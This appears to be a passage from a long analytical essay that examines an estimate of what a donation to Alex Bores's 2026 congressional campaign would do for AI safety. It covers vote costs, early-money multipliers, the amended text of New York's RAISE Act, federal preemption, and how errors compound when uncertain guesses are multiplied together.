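The Bores volunteer gave an example from that year's Democratic Senate primary in Iowa. Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points in the polls before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who won by about 25 points. If the money caused the whole swing, it moved the margin by about 75,000 votes, at roughly $130 per vote. The volunteer rounded this up to $200 to allow for other causes. The example is weak evidence of the average cost per vote, because people notice and retell the races in which money seems to have worked. It is better evidence that heavy spending in a primary can sometimes matter a great deal.

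The volunteer also estimated that a $3,500 gift to Bores brought about 25 votes on launch day and about 4 in the last weeks of the campaign. That is $140 a vote at the start, close to Neyman's figure, and $875 a vote at the end.

| Election | Source of the figure | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary primary | Neyman's rule of thumb | $100 |
| Governor, general election | Television ads and county results | $125 |
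| Senate primary in Iowa, 2026 | Campaign volunteer, from polls and the result | $130 to $200 |
| Congress, 1990 to 2000 | Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), as Dickens reports | $145 |
| Senate, general election | Television ads and county results | $200 |
| Bores primary, before the bonus for early money | Neyman | $300 |
| President, general election | Television ads and county results | $365 |
| Bores primary, last weeks | Campaign volunteer | $875 |
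| Close House race, general election | Neyman | $2,500 |

Neyman's $300 is in the middle of the table, which is reassuring, but none of the measured prices comes from a crowded Manhattan primary. Both figures for the Bores race come from supporters, and the later one is nearly three times the earlier.

### Early money

Neyman's multipliers for early money, 2 for gifts later in 2025 and 2.5 for launch day, are guesses. Operatives had told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. Neyman took the low end because operatives want donors to hurry, then added 0.5 for launch day, expecting a different kind of coverage if Bores beat the New York State record of $683,000 that Bottcher had raised on his first day. On these numbers, 60% of the value of a launch-day gift comes from persuading endorsers that the candidate can win, and perhaps from persuading other candidates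 not to run, rather than from buying ads.

The best-known research on this is a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica. It found that the top fundraiser in a contested primary usually won, and that candidates who fell behind in early fundraising were more likely to drop out within 90 days. Early money was also associated with more support from professional political organizations. These findings fit Neyman's story, but they don't give a multiplier.

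It is also consistent with money having no effect. Suppose every primary has two candidates, the stronger one wins 80% of the time, and donors give more to the stronger one in 80% of races. Even if money has no effect on the vote, the better-funded candidate will win 68% of the time. Bonica's paper acknowledges that donors may target the candidates who are most likely to win. To tell whether money affects the result, a researcher would need differences in early money that are unrelated to the candidates' prospects, and those are hard to find.

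The 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's new 6th district shows how the correlation can mislead. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed Carrick Flynn. Outside groups spent $12.3 million for Flynn and $1.7 million for his main rival, Andrea Salinas. Flynn had about 90% of all the money, which corresponds to roughly an 85% chance of winning on Bonica's chart. Salinas won with about twice as many votes. An 85% favorite loses fairly often, so one race doesn't refute the chart. But Flynn's money didn't come from the kind of support that usually produces it. Oregonians gave 80% of Salinas's itemized donations and 2.5% of Flynn's.

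This matters for Bores because Neyman was asking people all over the country to give. An endorser who sees only the first-day total may still take it as a sign of strength. An endorser who looks up the donors might conclude that the total mostly shows how many people worry about AI, and a hostile newspaper or super PAC can point that out to everyone else.

### Opponents' response

Neyman's 10% discount for hostile spending is also a guess, but one calculated from several assumptions. Neyman assumed an 80% chance that the AI industry's super PAC would oppose Bores even if he raised very little, and that it would then spend about $300,000 more for each extra $1 million he raised. Neyman also assumed that an extra $1 million would raise the chance of the super PAC joining the race by 5 points, and that if it joined, it would spend about $2 million against Bores. Neyman thought super PAC money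 was only a quarter as effective as early gifts to the campaign, because it doesn't win endorsements and a super PAC can't coordinate with a candidate. Together, these assumptions imply a loss of 6% from the additional spending and 2.5% from the higher chance of opposition, or 8.5% in total, which Neyman rounded up to 10%.

Dickens thought Neyman's 10% discount was too low but had no evidence for a better number. By June 2026 the Bores volunteer was describing $10 million in attack ads, five times what Neyman had assumed for a super PAC that joined because of the fundraising. If both of Neyman's spending figures were five times too low, the discount would be about 40%, and raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would cost about $130,000 on launch day instead of $85,000. But the discount depends on how much of the $10 million the donations provoked, and the super PAC might have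 spent all of it anyway to make an example of the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

### Dickens's replication

Dickens rebuilt this half of the chain in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges. The model has seven inputs:

- the cost of a vote
- turnout
- the margin of victory
- the chance that Bores is in the top two
- the chance that he is the one behind
- the discount for opponents' spending
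- the multiplier for early money

Dickens kept most of Neyman's central values, including a margin distributed uniformly from 0 to 30 points, but left out the Dirichlet model, judging it not worth the complexity. Dickens's 50% interval for the early-money multiplier runs from 1.33 to 3.

Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on the cost of a vote. Besides Bombardini and Trebbi's $145, Dickens found experiments with campaign mail by Alan Gerber that implied one changed vote for every 12 households, but didn't believe votes were that cheap. Dickens thought $300 was about right for New York but made the top of the 50% interval ten times the bottom. If the interval is centered on $300, it runs from about $95 to $950, which includes every figure in the table except Neyman's for a close general election.

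Dickens's 50% interval for the cost of raising the chance of winning by one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000. Neyman's launch-day interval was $40,000 to $170,000. Dickens centered the multiplier on 2, Neyman's value for gifts after launch day, so the $49,000 to $210,000 that Dickens inferred for those gifts is a fairer comparison. The top of Dickens's interval is about 11 times the bottom, compared with about 4 times for either of the other two intervals.

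The two estimates have similar centers, but this is weak confirmation because Dickens borrowed the structure and most of the central values. The replication also ranks the inputs by importance. The cost of a vote matters most by far, followed by the two numbers that Dickens called completely made up, the discount for opponents' spending and the multiplier for early money. Dickens thought that another five to ten hours of reading would produce a noticeably better figure for the cost of a vote, which is very little work given how much money donors were deciding about.

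However, the ranking depends partly on how the chain is built. Neyman multiplied the value of ads by 2 to allow for endorsements, so if ads turn out to be a third as effective, the endorsements also become a third as valuable, though there is no obvious reason they should. At $300 per vote, a dollar given in late 2025 buys 1/300 of a vote through ads and brings another 1/300 through endorsements, so a vote costs $150. Suppose Neyman was right about the endorsements and wrong only about the ads. If ads cost $950 per vote, multiplying by 2 gives a total cost of $475 per vote, but adding the two parts separately gives $228. If ads cost $95 per vote, multiplying gives $48 and adding gives $72.

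Multiplying would still be right if operatives know the ratio of early money's value to late money's value better than they know either value. If they don't, the price of ads matters much less to an early donor than Dickens's ranking suggests, and the value of an endorsement matters much more. The only evidence in Neyman's estimate for the value of an endorsement is the range of two to four that operatives quoted.

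## Estimating what a bill or an officeholder does to the risk

None of the four guesses in the policy half of Neyman's chain has been checked against an outcome. Micah Lasher beat Bores in the June 2026 primary, so nobody will see what Congress would have done with Bores as a member. But the guesses rest on assumptions about how governments work, and there is some evidence about those.

### The four guesses

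Neyman's first guess was that wise federal decisions on AI would make a catastrophe 5 percentage points less likely than unwise ones. That reduction can't be larger than the risk under unwise decisions, so anyone who puts that risk at 3% has to reject the estimate.

"Wise" is harder to define. Some people who worry about catastrophe want one national standard to replace state AI laws, and others think that would be a serious mistake. Both groups could accept the 5 points while having opposite policies in mind. An estimator could instead ask forecasters for the risk with and without one specific policy, such as mandatory outside audits. That would make clear what is being estimated, but the answers would still be opinions. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have a long record of saving lives, but they learned from many accidents, which would be impossible with extinction.

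The 10% for Congress is consistent with what happened in the year after Neyman wrote. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws that year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of them a statute. But Congress legislates rarely and in large packages, so one year without such a statute is weak evidence.

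Congress and the executive branch also depend on each other. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill passed and a secretary later stopped a dangerous model, neither branch could have done it alone, so giving Congress 10% of the credit, or any other share, would be arbitrary.

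The 2% is a bold estimate. The House has 435 members and is half of Congress, so an equal share for one representative is about 0.11%. Neyman gave Bores about 17 times that much influence on AI. Neyman argued that Bores might be the only member to put AI safety first, that Bores knew the subject, and that individual representatives can sometimes steer small parts of very large spending bills. Neyman thought Bores could plausibly get $1 billion for AI safety into a $7 trillion budget.

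Trahan's part in the FRONTIER Act is some evidence that one member can matter this much. Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded her, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. Four months after introducing the bill, she was proposing to change how it treats the states. But Trahan was in her fourth term, and by one count only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the Congress of 2019–2020 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Her example also weakens one of Neyman's reasons, because Bores would have found at least two members already working on a law about catastrophic AI risk.

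The doubling for influence outside Congress is the easiest guess to check, though only partly. Counting how many past House members later held cabinet-level jobs would show whether the 4% chance of getting one is too high, but not what a cabinet secretary could do about AI.

### A chain for a bill

An estimator can make a similar chain for a bill, with each factor assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

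reduction in risk = change in the chance of passage × chance that the content survives × share of dangerous development covered × compliance × cut in risk if every developer were covered and obeyed.

The last factor is the hardest to estimate because it has the same problem as Neyman's 5 points. But people can look up the outcomes of the first two, and several AI bills have now gone through both.

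An estimator who counts a bill as a success once the legislature passes it ignores the chance of a veto. California's SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, and accept liability if they broke the rules and caused a disaster. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

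One person's opposition seems to have mattered a lot. Traders on a prediction market put the bill's chance of being signed at about 50% until Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, urged Newsom to veto it, and then the price fell to 35%. These prices reflect only what traders believed, and the veto doesn't show whether they were right. But influencing a decision plausibly takes the least effort when a single undecided official makes the final choice.

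The effect of lobbying money looks much smaller. The economist Karam Kang's 2016 study covered all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it. Kang estimated a model in which companies on both sides choose how much to spend to change a policy's chance of enactment. The spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance, yet the estimated average return on lobbying was above 130%.

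The two findings fit together because the stakes are so large. If a policy is worth $500 million to an energy company, raising its chance of enactment by half a percentage point is worth $2.5 million on average, so $1 million of lobbying pays for itself even though it almost never changes the result. The study covers companies with money at stake in an established industry, and an advocate for a new kind of law may do better or worse. Still, anyone who claims that a modest budget adds 10 percentage points to a bill's chances needs an explanation, such as access to an undecided official.

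### What New York's legislature passed and what became law

Governor Hochul signed the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act that December. She did so on condition that lawmakers would amend the law in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memorandum, which objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." Lawmakers repealed the June text and replaced it, and Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026.

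The June version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Both versions define a frontier model partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they differ in most of their requirements for developers.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Text signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million |
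| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company must follow its own published safety framework |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Report it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report it if it leads to death or injury |
| Using a model inside the company | Counts as deployment, except for training and testing | Regular summaries of the risks go to the state |
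| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss from the June text is the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction under that text. The amended text from the New York State Senate punishes only failing to publish or report what it requires, making misleading statements, and breaking one's own framework. A company that writes an undemanding framework and follows it faces no penalty.

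Some of the changes make the law stronger. The final version creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that will receive the developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. The office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents from January 2028, which would be some of the first direct evidence on the compliance factor.

Both versions cover only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company that sells to the public can hardly avoid meeting that condition, but a foreign laboratory with no American customers can. The final law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so it would largely not apply to a military project. A company that has raised billions but not yet sold anything falls below the revenue threshold and is exempt from the main duties.

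### Filling in the chain

The provisions in the table are real, but nobody has measured how they affect extinction risk, so the numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They are estimates someone might have made in June 2025, just after the legislature voted.

| Factor | June text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this version takes effect and stays in force | 10% | 60% |
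| Share of dangerous development covered | 80% | 70% |
| Compliance | 50% | 90% |
| Cut in risk if every developer were covered and obeyed | 20 basis points | 2 basis points |
| Product | 0.80 basis points | 0.76 basis points |

The table has two columns because usually only part of a bill survives. Adding the columns gives about 1.6 basis points for passage, with a 30% chance that no version lasts. An estimator who assumed the June text would become law would have got 8 basis points, five times as much. Advocates are prone to this mistake because they are most familiar with the text they fought for.

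Compliance is higher for the amended text because it requires less, not because of its fines. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties. The June text's $10 million fine could have been up to a tenth of what the company had spent on computing for its frontier models. But that text banned "unreasonable risk", and companies could dispute what counts as unreasonable.

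The estimate of 2 basis points is low because the law has to be compared with what would have happened without it. California's own transparency law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and Cooley describes the amended RAISE Act as closely tracking it. California already requires most of the companies that New York covers to publish a safety framework. New York's law adds only what differs from California's, plus some protection in case California's law is repealed.

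The next step is to estimate how much the effort changes the bill's chance of passage. If a campaign adds 5 percentage points, it lowers the risk by 0.08 basis points. If lobbying adds half a point, which may be closer to what Kang's results would suggest, it lowers the risk by 0.008 basis points. Bores could claim credit for much more than 5 points. Neyman argued that a bill with such heavy opposition would normally never have reached a vote, and that Bores used a great deal of political capital to get it there.

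### Whether the law will stay in force

No federal statute overrides New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January, but a December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving notice, Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado's law addressed different harms, but New York could face similar pressure.

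The FRONTIER Act is the more direct threat. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the RAISE Act among its targets. The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

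In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones alone. The House will have a Democratic majority from January, which makes this version more likely to advance there. The FRONTIER Act would probably still displace most of the RAISE Act, because it is stricter. It would require annual independent audits and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But replacing a state law with a stronger federal one does not reduce safety, so the survival factor should account for what would replace the law as well as whether it lasts.

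### The rival for the seat

The 2% also has to account for who would otherwise hold the seat. That turned out to be Lasher, a rival with a record on the same issue. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

In October 2025, Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and Lasher 50–60%. Those odds imply that if Bores lost, Lasher would win about 70% of the time. If Lasher would do a fifth as much for AI safety as Bores, and any other winner a twentieth, the 2% falls to 1.7%. It falls to 1.1% if Lasher would do 60% as much as Bores, and to 0.7% if he would do 90% as much.

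Which of these is closest depends on how a member of Congress has influence. Two Democrats who supported the same state bill would probably vote the same way on most federal AI bills, so if votes matter most, replacing one with the other changes very little. Neyman's case for Bores was about leadership. Co-sponsoring a bill can take a legislator almost no effort, while Bores had to persuade reluctant leaders to allow a vote on the state bill. For a donor comparing candidates, the bills each one spent months on are much better evidence than lists of co-sponsors.

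The doubling for other routes should also count only the difference between Bores and Lasher. Lasher had been policy director for Governor Hochul and an aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, so he may have had as good a chance of higher office as Bores. If Lasher would sign the same AI bills as governor that Bores would, the chance of higher office adds almost nothing to the case for Bores.

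Neyman wrote before anyone knew who would win, and a low value for the rival was a reasonable guess with so many possible candidates. But subtracting the rival's value makes little difference only if the rivals are indifferent to AI. In a district where several candidates favor regulating AI, the difference in value between the top two may be a small fraction of either one's value.

### When the effect may be harmful

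Correcting a mistake about the rival can reduce the estimated effect to zero, and correcting other mistakes can make it negative. An estimate that only multiplies positive factors can't produce a negative result.

Backlash is the best-known way this could happen. Some people who favor AI safety laws think SB 1047 did more harm than good because it roused technology companies to fight later bills. Others reply that its ideas survived the veto and shaped the RAISE Act and SB 53, and Neyman leaned towards this view without being sure. Leading the Future has since raised more than $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios. It is hard to know how much SB 1047 contributed to this, since an industry with so much money at stake would probably have organized anyway.

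Supporters also argue that the backlash can help its target. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him and that the attacks lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in this story, and Bores's own fundraising could explain part of the rise. Still, Calvin's account is a reason to doubt that attack spending always hurts its target.

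Weak laws can also displace stronger ones. LawAI judged an earlier draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill the best framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it would override state laws. Supporters reply that one set of rules is better than many. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards."

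The two sides disagree about how likely a much stronger state law would be without the federal bill. Suppose, for example, that the bill cuts the risk by 6 basis points and the state laws it replaces cut it by 2, for a net gain of 4. Suppose also that, without the bill, some state might one day pass a law that cuts the risk by a further 20. If the chance of that is 10%, the bill gives up an expected 2 basis points and still helps. If the chance is 30%, it gives up 6 and does harm. The break-even chance is 20%.

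New York and California offer some evidence for a low figure, because California's governor vetoed a strong bill and New York's had one rewritten. But a frightening accident could quickly change the politics, and a federal ban on new state rules would then stop states from responding. Trahan's floor preemption would mostly avoid this problem, because states could still pass stronger laws. Someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger, though, and a court might read the test narrowly.

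Partisan sorting is slower and harder to see. If the donors and candidates most identified with AI safety are Democrats, Republicans may come to treat it as a Democratic cause. That matters because one party can rarely pass a contested law alone. Between 2001 and 2022, Democrats held both chambers of Congress and the White House for only four years, and for most of that time they lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Gaining a Democratic vote for AI safety could do more harm than good if it drives away Republican votes.

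The reply is that politicians haven't yet sorted by party on AI safety. Obernolte, a Republican, is the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Axios reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, and that he later won his race for the state Senate in June 2026 while attacking the industry's election spending. Two politicians are a small sample, though, and the pressure on Fiefia suggests that party loyalty and support for AI safety can conflict.

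An estimator can include these risks by giving the factor a chance of being negative. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Bores would have moved Congress 2% towards wise decisions and a 20% chance that he would have moved it 2% the other way. The average is 1.2%, so the estimate falls by two-fifths. With a 60% chance of helping, the average is 0.4%, a fifth of the original figure. A wide range around the 2%, such as 0.5% to 8%, doesn't include these risks, because every value in it is still an improvement.

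## How errors grow when guesses are multiplied

Neyman's estimate of $4.25 million per basis point is the product of eight guesses, four in each half of the chain. Its likely error depends on how uncertain each guess is, and even more on whether the guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Errors combine as ratios

The baker guessed that the town has 20,000 households and that each buys a loaf and a half a week, or 30,000 loaves in total. Suppose the town really has 25,000 households that buy 1.2 loaves each. The first guess is too low by a factor of 1.25 and the second too high by the same factor, so the total is right. If the households buy 1.9 loaves each instead, both guesses are too low, and the total is too low by a factor of almost 1.6.

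Logarithms make this easier to handle because they turn multiplication into addition. If Y is the product of n factors,

ln Y = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln Xₙ

The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22 and the logarithm of 1/1.25 is −0.22, so the baker's two errors add up to zero.

The spread of an estimate is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. An estimate with a spread of 0.7 is within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. To combine spreads, square them first. Let a and b be the errors in two logarithms. The squared error of their sum is (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If a tells you nothing about b, the product ab is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero, which leaves a² + b². The average squared error is the variance, so the variances of independent factors add:

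spread of the product = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If all n factors have the same spread s, the product has a spread of s√n, so quadrupling the number of factors only doubles the spread.

Estimators usually turn an interval into a spread by assuming that the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, which makes the quantity lognormal. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 spreads on each side of the middle, and a 50% interval extends 0.674 spreads.

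### Eight guesses, each within a factor of three

Suppose each of the eight guesses has a 90% interval from a third of the guess to three times the guess. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and dividing by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.668 for the logarithm of each guess. Multiplying by √8 gives 1.89 for the logarithm of the product. The 90% interval for the product runs from about 1/22 of the estimate to 22 times the estimate, or from $190,000 to $95 million per basis point.

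Multiplying the eight low ends together, and then the eight high ends, gives an interval of 3⁸, or 6,561 times either way. That is far too wide, because it takes eight large errors in the same direction to get there. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a shortcut that avoids this mistake. If the top of each factor's interval is r times the bottom, the top of the interval for a product of n factors is r^√n times the bottom. Here r is 9 and n is 8, so the top is 9^√8, or about 500, times the bottom, which is about 22 times either way.

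A factor of three is too wide an error range for some of these guesses. The 10% discount for opponents' spending leaves 90% of a donation's effect, which would be three times too high only if the true discount were 70%. For the guess that Bores might improve Congress by 2%, a factor of three may be too narrow.

Because the spreads are squared, the most uncertain factor has a large effect on the total. Suppose the 2% could be off by ten times either way and the other seven guesses by three. The 90% interval for the product is then 41 times either way, compared with 22 if all eight guesses could be off by three. If research settled the 2% exactly, the interval would shrink to 18 times either way, but settling any other factor would only bring it down to about 35. Research therefore helps most when it goes to the most uncertain guess, although in a political chain that is often the one nobody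 can research.

### When the guesses lean the same way

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) shows why independent errors partly cancel. It uses the example of someone guessing a quantity whose true value is a trillion. A single guess might be 100 million or 10,000 trillion, which is wrong by a factor of 10,000. The trillion is then split into 16 equal factors of about 5.6, and the person guesses either 3.2 or 10 for each, at random. Four such runs gave 32 billion, 10 trillion, 320 billion and 32 billion. The worst two are wrong by a factor of about 32, and the square-root rule puts the typical error at a factor of 10.

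But if all 16 guesses are low, their product is 100 million, and if all 16 are high, it is 10,000 trillion. Those are the two answers the person would have given without splitting the question, so in this example splitting helps only because the errors in the guesses are independent.

One person's guesses about one cause are unlikely to be that independent. A 20% error is hard to notice in any one factor, but an estimator who overstates each of eight factors by 20% ends up with a product 4.3 times the true value. If the errors went up or down at random, the product would typically be off by a factor of 1.7.

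The usual measure of this is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of factors, the 2ab terms no longer average zero, and the variance of the logarithm of the product becomes

n × s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight factors and a correlation of 0.3, the last bracket is 3.1, so the variance roughly triples.

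| Correlation between each pair of guesses | Spread of the product | 90% interval, either way | Neyman's price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 22 times | $190,000 to $95 million |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 57 times | $74,000 to $240 million |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 240 times | $18,000 to $1 billion |
| 1 | 5.34 | 6,561 times | $650 to $28 billion |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, but the correlation is probably above zero because one person picked all eight numbers. Someone who thinks that legislators shape what happens with AI will tend to give high figures for Congress's share of the important decisions, for what one member can do, and for the value of a later cabinet job. Neyman acknowledged that the 1 in 5,000 is "sensitive to my particular views on AI". A supporter may also overrate both a candidate's chances and the candidate's influence, which would correlate the errors in the two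 halves of the chain.

The Drake equation, an older example, estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Published answers run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, repeat a common observation that the answer seems to depend heavily on whether its author is an optimist or a pessimist. You would expect this if authors skew their guesses for several factors in the same direction, though the observation is an impression rather than a measured correlation.

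Correlation can also make the result more precise. *From Univariate to Multivariate Uncertainty Calculation* (2010) points out that the effect depends on the signs of the terms. A factor that divides, such as the cost of a vote, enters the sum of logarithms with a minus sign. Crowded, expensive races may be closer than most, so an estimator who underrates how hard-fought a primary will be could put both the cost of a vote and the chance of a close finish too low. These errors would partly cancel, because the first makes the donation look better and the second makes it look worse.

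If different people estimated different factors, the errors would be less correlated, because they would not all reflect one author's temperament. This would help less if the estimators all belonged to the same small community of people worried about AI.

### The typical result and the average result

Suppose a guess is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. The true value is then either a third of the guess or three times the guess, and the average of those two is 1.67 times the guess. The errors are equal as ratios, but the larger value is further from the guess than the smaller one, so the average is higher than the guess.

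The same thing happens to the whole product. The truth is equally likely to fall above or below its median, and its mean is the expected value. For a lognormal quantity with spread s, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, or about 6 times the median at a spread of 1.89.

So an estimator who knows less gets a higher expected value. If the eight intervals widen from a factor of three either way to a factor of five, the median stays the same, but the mean rises from 6 times the median to 46 times. The donation's expected value becomes almost eight times higher without any new evidence in its favor.

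This can be correct. If an action really has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good, its expected value should reflect that. But the extra value comes from the top of the range, where the estimator has the least evidence. At a spread of 1.89, the most favorable 5% of cases account for about 60% of the mean. This reliance on the top of the range is one reason to apply shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards what is typical of similar options.

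Estimators rarely say whether a guess like "2%" is a median or a mean, and Neyman didn't either. If the eight numbers are medians (with the cost of a vote converted to votes per dollar), the expected effect is six times their product, and the price falls to about $700,000 per basis point. If they are means, $4.25 million is already the price based on expected value, and a typical outcome is a sixth as good, or about $25 million per basis point.

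With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a mean 250 times the median. That is hard to take seriously, because half of the mean comes from cases in which the donation works more than 64,000 times better than the median. In those cases, cutting the probability of an AI catastrophe by one basis point would cost less than $67, so a single $3,500 gift would cut it by more than half a percentage point, which is implausible. A lognormal curve has no upper limit, so when the spread is this large, its mean depends mostly on impossible cases.

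### Price per vote or votes per dollar

The same effect explains why votes that cost either $150 or $600 averaged $375 each when we averaged the prices, but $240 when we averaged the votes a dollar buys. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives an extreme example, a program that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The cost per life is $10,000, $100 or about $50, which average about $3,400. But the program saves 100 lives on average, which is $100 per life. The first average is 34 times higher because almost all of it comes from the case where the program saves only one life.

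In the example, the cost is fixed and the result is uncertain. The post originally got the opposite case wrong, where the cost is uncertain and the result is fixed, as with the votes. Commenters pointed out that donors nearly always give a fixed amount, so they should average the effect per dollar, and the author corrected the post. Giving What We Can's *The DALY illusion part II averaging* gives the same advice for health programs. Averaging the costs is right for someone who has committed to finishing a single job whatever it costs, such as a group that will keep paying until a particular bill passes.

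Neyman's and Dickens's ranges for the price of one percentage point of winning probability show how much this matters. The spread is the logarithm of the ratio of the top of a 50% interval to the bottom, divided by 1.349. The rest of the table assumes that both ranges are lognormal.

| | Neyman, launch day | Dickens, later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | $40,000 to $170,000 | $36,000 to $380,000 |
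| Spread | 1.07 | 1.75 |
| 90% interval | $14,000 to $480,000 | $6,600 to $2.1 million |
| Median price | $82,000 | $117,000 |
| Average of the prices | $147,000 | $540,000 |
| Price implied by average points per dollar | $46,000 | $25,000 |

Dickens's range has the higher median price, as it should, because Neyman expected launch-day money to go further. But on the last row, the right one for a donor with a fixed sum, Dickens's range makes the gift look nearly twice as good as Neyman's does, entirely because Dickens was less sure.

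The low end of Dickens's range is also doubtful. With Neyman's values for everything else, a price of $6,600 per point would mean that a vote costs about $19, a fifth of what Neyman assumed for an ordinary primary. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has reason to cut off the bottom of the range before taking the average. Doing so would barely change the median but would lower the expected value a lot.

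### What disappears when every factor is a single number

Sandberg and colleagues built a toy version of the Drake equation to show what can go wrong with point estimates. It multiplies nine numbers to get the probability that intelligent life arises around a star. Each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the product is 1 in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 with intelligent life. By this calculation, the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

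They then had a computer draw the nine numbers at random many times. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws. The average number of stars with intelligent life is 100 in both calculations, but the median is only about 9, because a few draws with very many such stars pull up the average.

Their main model replaces the toy numbers with ranges for the seven real factors. The range for the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet is by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten. The model gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilizations and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number is below one.

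Those 50 factors of ten are the team's own judgment, and a skeptic could reasonably call them excessive. But a second method, which randomly recombines values that other researchers had published for each factor, still gives a 30% chance that the expected number is below one. Its distribution has a mean of 53 million and a median of 100.

The chance of an empty galaxy depends on how often the product is tiny, so the average doesn't help estimate it. A political donor giving a small sum, however, mostly wants the average. If the factors are independent and each guess is a mean, multiplying eight single numbers gives the right expected value, and adding ranges doesn't change it. But the single numbers don't show how often the gift would do next to nothing, which matters to a donor choosing between a campaign and something safer, and to anyone who later compares the estimate with what happened.

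### Probabilities can't exceed 100%

A lognormal range also fails for large probabilities, because it can go above 100%. Carlsmith put 80% on the second premise of his chain, and a range of three times either way would run from 27% to 240%. His final estimate of about 5% can be at most 20 times too low, however unsure he is of each premise, but it could be far more than 20 times too high. A range that is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale ignores this limit and puts too much weight on high values.

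One fix is to apply the error to the odds instead of the probability. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing and multiplying those odds by three gives odds from 1.33 to 1 up to 12 to 1, or probabilities from 57% to 92%. For small probabilities the two methods almost agree. Neyman's 2% becomes 0.7% to 5.8%, compared with 0.67% to 6% when the error is applied to the probability. For the chance that life begins, Sandberg and colleagues instead drew a rate, which can be any positive number, and converted it to a probability with 1 − e^(−rate). A rate of 0.01 gives about 1%, and a rate of 3 gives 95%.

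Some limits on an estimate come from its subject instead of the arithmetic. A candidate with a 20% chance of winning can't raise that chance by more than 80 percentage points, no matter how cheap votes are.

### Simulating the chain

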